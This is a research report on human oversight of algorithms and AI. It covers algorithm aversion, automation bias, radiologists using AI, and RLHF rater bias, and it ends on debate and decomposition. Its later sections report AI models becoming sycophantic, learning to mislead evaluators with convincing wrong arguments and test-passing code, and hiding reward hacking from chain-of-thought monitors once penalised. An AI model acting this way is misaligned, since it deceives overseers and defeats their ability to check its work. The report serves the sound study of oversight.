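The fourth company, a retailer, shows how a scorer can badly misjudge people by mistaking their aim. Upward changes there raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but the planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the most extreme cases, rather than the most likely sales. That can be a sensible aim, as the newsvendor problem shows, so the objection about other aims was correct here. The planners' method still had serious faults. They called their figures forecasts, so other managers could easily misread them, and nobody had worked out what risk of running out was acceptable or checked whether the shops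 held too much stock. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely sales first, then adjusting for the costs of too much or too little stock.

They also recommend recording the reason for every change. In their survey of forecasters, 69% said their companies did this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. Without such records, a company can't tell which reasons tend to lead to good overrides.

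Such records can also help a company find faults in the software. Suppose warehouse workers often ignore an algorithm's choice of box and take a larger one. Some may do this because they know an item is fragile and needs padding, while the algorithm has no data on fragility. Others may find the tighter packing awkward. If the workers note their reasons, the company can add fragility to the data and decide whether the smaller box is worth the extra effort.

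## How people use an algorithm's advice

Court and company records can show that an override did harm, but they seldom show why the person made it. Experiments can reveal more about the reasons, because researchers control what people know about an algorithm and can score the results. These studies have found that some people trust algorithms too little and others too much, and that even people who take an algorithm's advice seriously may combine it badly with what they already know.

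### Losing confidence after seeing errors

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that it arises when people see an algorithm make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read the applications of real former students and predicted how each had ranked on a mixture of grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

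The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. The second saw 15 of the model's predictions and how far off those were. The third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

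The model was off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, so nearly everyone should have chosen the model. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen that it was more accurate than they were. Seeing their own larger errors did not discourage people from using their own predictions in the same way. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was just over 3 among people who had not seen its results and about 2.5 among those who had. Confidence in their own predictions barely differed between the groups.

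The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, although their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, but people were wrong to respond by choosing their own, less accurate forecasts. Participants who had no practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The true figures were 6 and 2.

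The effect was sometimes modest. In the biggest airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants also thought that the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In the admissions task, they thought people were better at detecting exceptions too, which is the broken-leg argument again. That belief led them to bet on human predictions that had a correlation of only 0.16 with the outcomes, compared with 0.53 for the model's.

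These findings suggest a problem for oversight, because an overseer's job is to look for errors. Someone who checks a system that is right 95% of the time will see a wrong answer about once in 20 cases, and may never see a similar record of their own mistakes. Looking for errors could therefore make a good overseer too ready to overrule a good system.

### A small amount of control

Letting people adjust an algorithm's answers makes them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They truthfully told participants that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between using the model unchanged and relying only on themselves, 32% chose the model. That share was 76% when they could change each prediction by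 up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the model's 20 predictions.

How much people could adjust the model's predictions hardly mattered, as long as they could adjust them. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions. This rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to either 5 or 10 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. People who chose the model did not use the full adjustment allowed. They moved its predictions by an average of 5 percentiles when the limit was 10, and by 1.3 when it was 2.

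These participants also predicted more accurately than those who could not change the model, because more of them used it. In an experiment with 1,040 people, letting participants change half of the predictions by any amount raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77% but did not improve accuracy, partly because some people made large changes to those predictions.

Limiting how much people can adjust a model's predictions is a good way to persuade them to use a model that is better than they are, but a poor way to catch the model's serious mistakes. Someone who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test might need to lower a prediction by 40 percentiles, which a limit of 2 would prevent. A yes/no decision, such as whether to grant bail, can't be adjusted slightly at all. An organisation that gives overseers only token control may therefore satisfy them without getting much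 oversight.

Some participants were always shown the model's predictions but could use them as much or as little as they liked. They also did better than people who had to either accept the model's predictions unchanged or not use them at all. In the maths experiment, none of them had an average error above 28 percentiles. The researchers think the model's prediction acted as an anchor. Anchoring usually causes errors, but it helps when the anchor is closer to the truth than people's own estimates would have been.

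### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite preference, known as algorithm appreciation. Researchers often measure it by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice and letting them revise. If someone guesses that a photograph shows 100 people, reads advice that says 200 and changes the guess to 140, they have moved 40% of the way to the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.4. The researchers then compare how much weight people give the same advice when they think it comes from an algorithm and when they think it comes from a person.

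Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm Appreciation*, 2019) found that people generally gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. This held for estimates about an image and for forecasts of how popular songs would be and whether people would be attracted to each other. Other researchers expected the reverse when Logg and colleagues asked them to predict the result.

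People's preference for the algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. Professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. An overseer is often an experienced professional comparing an algorithm's answer with their own.

These results fit with algorithm aversion better than the two names suggest. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were also more confident in the model than in themselves until they saw its errors. People there also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though that compares separate experiments.

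### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough attention to evidence against it. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They also sometimes followed the aid's wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

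For an overseer who relies on alarms, missing a fault because no alarm sounded is an especially serious risk. This error is also harder to notice than following bad advice, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to ask a question. Fluent text may also be a risk, as when people defer to a language model's confidently worded answer.

Algorithm aversion and automation bias call for opposite remedies, so telling people in general to trust AI more, or less, could easily make things worse. The same overseer may be prone to both, rejecting a system's next few good answers after an obvious failure but no longer checking its answers after a long run of good ones.

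### What the reviews of preferences found

Two large reviews from 2025 tried to explain when people prefer AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It proposed that people prefer AI only if they think both that it is more capable than a person at the task and that the task does not require personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and sorting large datasets. In therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, they want someone who will recognise what is unusual about them.

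The review measured preferences in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). People favoured AI by 0.27 when both conditions held and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first situation and 36% in the second. People's beliefs about a task therefore matter, but they leave a lot of variation unexplained.

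*Not all AI is created equal*, a 2025 review by Zehnle and colleagues, covered 440 results from consumer research on about 76,000 people. On average, consumers were slightly averse to AI (*d* = −0.21). The aversion has shrunk over time, especially in judgements of how competent AI is, and was close to zero in the most recent years covered. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may have exaggerated it.

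A review by Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms, while one by Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots. The reviews drew on different sets of studies, so neither result reliably predicts how people will react to a particular machine.

Preferences also don't show whether someone uses AI well. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did. An overseer who likes a system may still accept its wrong answers and reject its right ones. To measure how well people use AI, researchers need to know what they would have decided without it, what they decided with it, and the right answer.

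### Radiologists with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected all three for 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities. The main results concern two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one in the heart and central chest. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and also gave a probability for each abnormality.

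The researchers independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. Most radiologists assessed 60 patients, 15 under each of the four combinations, and never saw the same patient twice.

The researchers also had some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, to find out how it changed individual readings. Thirty-three radiologists read X-rays of 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. Another 35 read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

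Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. If the specialists all missed something that the AI detected, the AI's finding would be counted as an error. But the main results were similar when the researchers defined the standard in other ways, or used only the cases where the panel's view was clear.

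The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided ones would have been even more accurate, so the radiologists had information the AI lacked. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

However, seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists did take them into account, since the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. They also spent about 4% longer on each case. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

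The gains and losses from the AI's advice roughly cancelled out on average. The advice helped when the AI put the chance of an abnormality close to zero, but did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped when the radiologist had been unsure without it, and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. People who use extra information correctly should not, on average, become less accurate, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

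### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' revised probabilities with the ones Bayes' rule would give. Here the rule multiplies the odds from a radiologist's own reading by the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times likelier its prediction is with the abnormality than without it. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the researchers could describe each revision with two weights:

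log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

A perfect reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI's prediction added to what they already knew. The researchers define automation bias as *b* being larger than *d*, and automation neglect as *b* being smaller. In the best-fitting version of the equation, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view.

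The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, but this cannot explain why the advice sometimes did harm. Someone who adjusts their answer in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the best answer than if they had not adjusted it. The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

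Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 60% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it, so it is six times as likely when the disease is present. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

If the AI also gives 40%, and its prediction is based only on the same shadow, the prediction adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will multiply the odds by six again, getting 36 to 9, or 80%.

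The mistake can also make people revise their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's prediction is 25%, based on both the shadow and a reassuring detail that the radiologist missed. Since this prediction uses everything the radiologist noticed and more, the radiologist should lower their estimate from 40% to 25%. But 25% is well above the 10% for patients in general, so a radiologist who forgets that it already reflects the shadow will treat it as further evidence of disease and raise their estimate.

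The table shows the radiologist's final probability in both cases. The last column uses the experiment's estimate of 0.26 for the weight on the AI and, for simplicity, full weight on the radiologist's own view.

| What the AI's prediction depends on | AI's probability | Correct answer | Shared evidence counted twice | Counted twice, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shadow only | 40% | 40% | 80% | 52% |
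| The shadow and a reassuring detail | 25% | 25% | 67% | 47% |

Giving the AI too little weight makes the errors in the table smaller but does not remove them. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight, while still counting the shadow twice, would do worse in both cases. Telling overseers to trust an AI more could therefore make their judgments less accurate if they already have most of its evidence.

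The experiment's results look like the second row. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, while correct reasoning would have lowered them. The researchers estimated that in 22.5% of readings, treating the AI's evidence as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction. The AI's advice increased the average error in those readings. In another 25%, treating the evidence as independent pointed the radiologist in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the advice clearly helped.

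These weights describe the group as a whole, and about 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. The estimates also depend on a statistical model of what each radiologist already knew, which nobody can observe directly. But the harm from uncertain predictions appears in the raw results, which don't depend on that model.

People in different jobs can make different mistakes when weighing an AI's advice against their own information. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring described a separate experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. He said they mainly overestimated their own information, while the radiologists mainly underestimated the AI. If so, fact-checkers may need to see their own error rates, and radiologists may need to see the AI's.

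Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, or training AI to concentrate on information that its users don't already have. The second idea would bring the AI's evidence closer to being independent of the users' own, as they assume it is. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but more useful as an adviser. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how the radiologists behaved, most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's advice.

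### Whether people and AI do better together

A review of other experiments suggests that the radiologists were not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The review used Hedges' *g*, which, like Cohen's *d*, expresses differences in units of standard deviation.

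People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. Many reports of successful collaboration include only the first comparison. That comparison is the right one if the law or common sense rules out leaving the decision to the AI. If the AI could work alone, the second comparison shows whether involving a person raises accuracy.

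The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in much human oversight.

One group of experiments in the review shows the contrast well because every task used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time. The table gives the accuracy for two of the tasks.

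| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People raised accuracy on the bird task from the AI's 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes in every 100 cases. On the hotel reviews, where the break-even ratio was 2.7, they changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and if it is true, overseers may judge poorly when to trust the AI in domains where untrained intuition is poor.

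Part of the average loss may come from the method. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard will slightly exaggerate the loss when the scores are close, for the same reason that the winning warehouse layout looked better than it was. This is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54. A bigger concern is that the experiments varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank. The AI systems are also old. As AI improves, more tasks will move into the group where the AI is better alone, and if the pattern holds, human involvement will lower accuracy more often.

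The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either the person or the AI alone by 0.19, although this gain could be due to chance. Only three of the experiments divided a task in advance between the person and the AI, and they also showed a small gain that was not statistically significant.

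### Explanations and feedback

Designers often have the AI explain its answers to help overseers notice when it has relied on something irrelevant. An explanation might highlight part of an X-ray or list the facts that most affected a credit score. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was significantly changed how well people and AI did together.

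Berger and colleagues think this is because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They went back to the 74 papers behind the review and recorded how each experiment worked. Participants typically had a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each case). Only 10 of the papers included any conditions with outcome feedback.

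When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, they did clearly worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone. They may have done better than either did alone when they also got feedback.

| Conditions with explanations | Number of results | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

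Feedback did not seem to matter when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can use feedback to learn when to rely on the AI. People who repeatedly see that the AI is wrong when its explanation mentions a certain feature can start to distrust it in those cases. Without feedback, they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. An explanation may also draw attention to evidence they have already taken into account, and so encourage them to count it twice.

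The evidence for this is still weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the estimate rests on only 24 results. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks. However, the pattern persisted when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other features in the original review. In the three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a better AI over time when they had useful information to learn from.

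The case against explanations is stronger when overseers get no feedback, and many, like the lender and the courier, get little or none. An organisation that wants its overseers to learn from explanations could have them practise on old cases with known outcomes. It could then measure how often they overturn right answers, and how often they overturn wrong ones, before it lets them overrule the system.

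## How human raters' errors enter a model's training

Developers usually train a model to produce answers that human raters like, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters wrongly prefer one kind of answer, the model can learn to produce it, and the mistake can affect everyone who uses the model.

### From ratings to a trained model

The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices. Training requires scores for far more answers than people could ever read, so the developers use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score, or reward *r*. In the most common version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

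1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

The developers then adjust the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely, while keeping it fairly close to the original. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the ideal result of this step, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where β measures how strongly the developers train for reward. A simpler method is to have the model write many answers and keep the one with the highest reward.

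### A bonus for sounding sure

Suppose a user asks whether a drug works, and the only evidence is a trial with 12 patients. The right answer is that the trial is too small to tell, and a wrong answer is that the drug clearly works. Careful raters value the right answer one point more than the wrong one, so they choose it 73% of the time.

If raters are also so tired that a fifth of their choices are random, they choose the right answer 68% of the time, and its lead in reward shrinks to about 0.8 points. It still has the higher reward, and 10,000 comparisons are enough to measure the 68% to within about one percentage point. Random error can do more harm when ratings are few, because picking the highest-scoring of many answers then favours those that the reward model overrates by chance, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

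Suppose instead that every rater adds 1.5 points for a confident tone. The wrong answer now leads by half a point, and raters choose it 62% of the time. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of this lead more precise. If the original model gives the right answer 80% of the time, the odds of a right answer after training are 4 × e^β with careful raters and 4 × e^(−β/2) with raters who add the bonus.

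| Training strength β | Right answers, careful raters | Right answers, raters who add the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 92% | 71% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 25% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3% |

Training favours the answer with the highest total of the quality raters can see and the bonus they give for confidence. A right and confident answer would score highest, but when the evidence is weak, the right answer has to be hesitant.

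The bonus has to outweigh only the difference in quality that raters can see. If they know so little statistics that they notice only a quarter of the one-point difference, a bonus of 0.3 is enough to make them rate the wrong answer higher. The same small bias therefore does more damage in subjects where people judge poorly.

### What raters reward

Real raters do seem to give such bonuses. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertively worded answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the answers were. This preference encourages sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users who are wrong.

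The problem also appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. OpenAI later attributed the flattery partly to giving too much weight to short-term feedback from users, who may enjoy flattery more than paid raters do.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when biased ratings make a model more sycophantic. With weak training, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. This may not happen even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth pair, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The difference in reward, measured as the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, is about 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average is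 slightly below zero, so training would make the model slightly less sycophantic. Training changes little if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because there are few such answers to reinforce.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of many answers made the model more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other questions, the same procedure made the model less sycophantic.

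### Whether training makes errors harder to see

A bias towards agreement or confidence might be harmless if raters could still recognise the trained model's wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests.

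The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one that predicted people's judgements of similar arguments and one that predicted the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human ratings. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

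| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers that people caught, *c* in the break-even calculation, therefore fell from 59% to 35% in the first case. People approved more of the models' answers overall, although the models had become hardly any more accurate. People had not become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

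After training, the question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed the tests people tended to write. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but that model's programs usually failed the evaluator's first test.

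In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these results. They inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model had not seen the passages at all. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, but it could still reward persuasive ones. The code had also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

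Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences as the reward, this time giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, the model learned little, so the missing text was probably the main problem. They did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

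The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but they show what can happen when rewards barely depend on whether an answer is right. Rewards could also barely depend on correctness if raters have all the data from a statistical study but cannot tell a sound analysis from a bad one.

### Penalising what an overseer can see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. A model might, for example, write that it will make a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Penalising such statements during training may remove them without stopping the cheating.

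*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to cheating appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

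This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Suppose honest work scores 0, a shortcut scores one point more, and mentioning the shortcut loses two points. An open shortcut then scores −1 and a silent one +1. The penalty makes honest work better than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut still scores highest. Removing the shortcut's advantage, for example with tests that it cannot pass, would remove the reason to take it, whether openly or silently.

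OpenAI had found much the same thing in 2025, according to the essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*. When researchers rewarded a model for cheating but punished it for reasoning openly about cheating, the model learned to cheat in ways they couldn't detect by monitoring its reasoning.

Companies find it surprisingly hard to keep a model's written reasoning from affecting its reward. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an error at Anthropic that exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood Research thinks someone checking 100 random episodes would probably have noticed it. Software could also look for such errors by changing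 only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes. The post's author doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. A developer can use such a tool to detect bad behaviour, but training the model to produce better readings would make them less trustworthy.

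### Weighting, pooling and discussion

More accurate ratings would help. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. But they got the correct answers from several people working without time limits, or from a full set of program tests, and developers cannot do either for every rating.

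A cheaper idea, which AISI proposes to test, is to weight raters' judgments by their confidence. Suppose six raters prefer a wrong answer and are 90% confident, while four prefer the right one and are 70% confident. Weighting by confidence raises support for the wrong answer from 60% to 66%. This could have happened in the question-answering experiment, where training led people to approve more wrong answers with complete confidence. In programming, they more often reported 75% confidence. The bonuses did not reward honest probabilities, so these figures are only a rough guide. It might be better to give less weight to raters whose confidence has poorly predicted their accuracy on questions with known answers.

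Pooling raters can make a shared bias worse. In the drug example, each rater has a 62% chance of choosing the confident wrong answer, so a majority of 101 independent raters chooses it about 99% of the time. If developers train the reward model on majority verdicts, the wrong answer's lead grows from half a point to about five points. Even training at β = 1 would then reduce the share of right answers from 80% to less than 3%. Recording how many raters chose each answer would avoid this exaggeration, but not the original bias.

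Discussion could correct errors that averaging can't, because one rater who knows that 12 patients are too few can explain this to the others. AISI cites a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which discussion greatly improved a crowd's accuracy. But raters who trust a chatbot because it sounds confident may trust a colleague for the same reason. AISI treats the effect of discussion on training as an open question.

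Some researchers think collecting preferences is the wrong approach. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two answers does not show whether the rater valued accuracy or agreement. Even so, developers can sometimes correct for a bias they know about.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. By the same method, a penalty of half a point for the confident wrong answer in the drug example would keep right answers at 80%. That is much better than 25%, but careful raters would have raised the share above 90%. Developers also need to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers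 did not test their exact penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

They also suspect that ratings are more biased when people rate answers to their own questions, since people may prefer answers that match their own mistakes. If so, having someone else rate the answers would be an easy improvement.

### AI raters

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters. These models are cheap, work without fatigue and may draw on more knowledge than the people they replace, but they may make the same mistakes as the model they rate.

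Suppose a model and an AI rater each answer 90 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the rater will on average share only one of the model's ten errors, and can catch the other nine. If they share seven errors, the rater can catch only three, although it is just as accurate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would predict. In the example, the model and the rater would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they share seven errors, the figure is 94%. The excess is 12 points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.67. The paper's measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and the probability they assign to each answer.

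The researchers then had nine AI judges assess 39 models' answers to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but the relationship remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for another model, although the two had scored 41% and 51% respectively on a multiple-choice version of the test.

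Using a judge from a different company therefore helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, so such judges may be getting harder to find. The models in the study are now old, so developers should measure the overlap in mistakes again for any judge they plan to use. This requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in the subjects where developers most need help with rating.

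## Dividing a hard judgement into easier ones: debate, critique and decomposition

Someone who can't tell whether a long statistical analysis is right may still be able to check one sum in it. Several methods of scalable oversight build on this by replacing a question that is too hard for an overseer with smaller ones the overseer can answer, then using those answers to judge the whole. How well this works depends heavily on who picks the smaller questions.

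### Decomposition and critique

In decomposition, somebody splits a task into parts and people judge the parts separately. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits the idea to the research organisation Ought, which called it factored cognition. To check a report on a new drug, one person might look at how the researchers chose their patients, another at the arithmetic, and a third at whether the conclusion would follow if both were sound.

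Small errors in judging each part add up when there are many parts. Decomposition also works badly when the parts affect one another. Someone who asks separately about a house's street, age and kitchen, for example, will miss how they combine.

An AI critic looks for faults in another AI's answer, so the overseer can check only the faults it reports instead of every part of the answer. This should help people overturn more wrong answers, provided they recognise a real fault once they see it. It may also lead them to overturn more right answers, since a critic trained to find faults may report some that don't exist. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that one such critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but that people working with CriticGPT did not do better than CriticGPT alone.

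An overseer who can't tell real faults from invented ones could set up a debate, in which another AI answers the critic and the critic replies.

### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Two systems receive a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

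Suppose an AI, the claimant, says that 40,900 of a bank's 1,048,576 past loans ended in default, or 3.9%. The true number is 52,400, or 5.0%. No judge could read a million files. A second AI, the challenger, disputes the figure, so the claimant must split the loans in half and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to 40,900, so at least one must be wrong. The challenger points to a wrong half, the claimant splits that half in the same way, and so on.

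| Splits so far | Loans still in dispute | Defaults claimed | Defaults in the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 40,900 | 52,400 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 14,900 | 26,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 38 | 49 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

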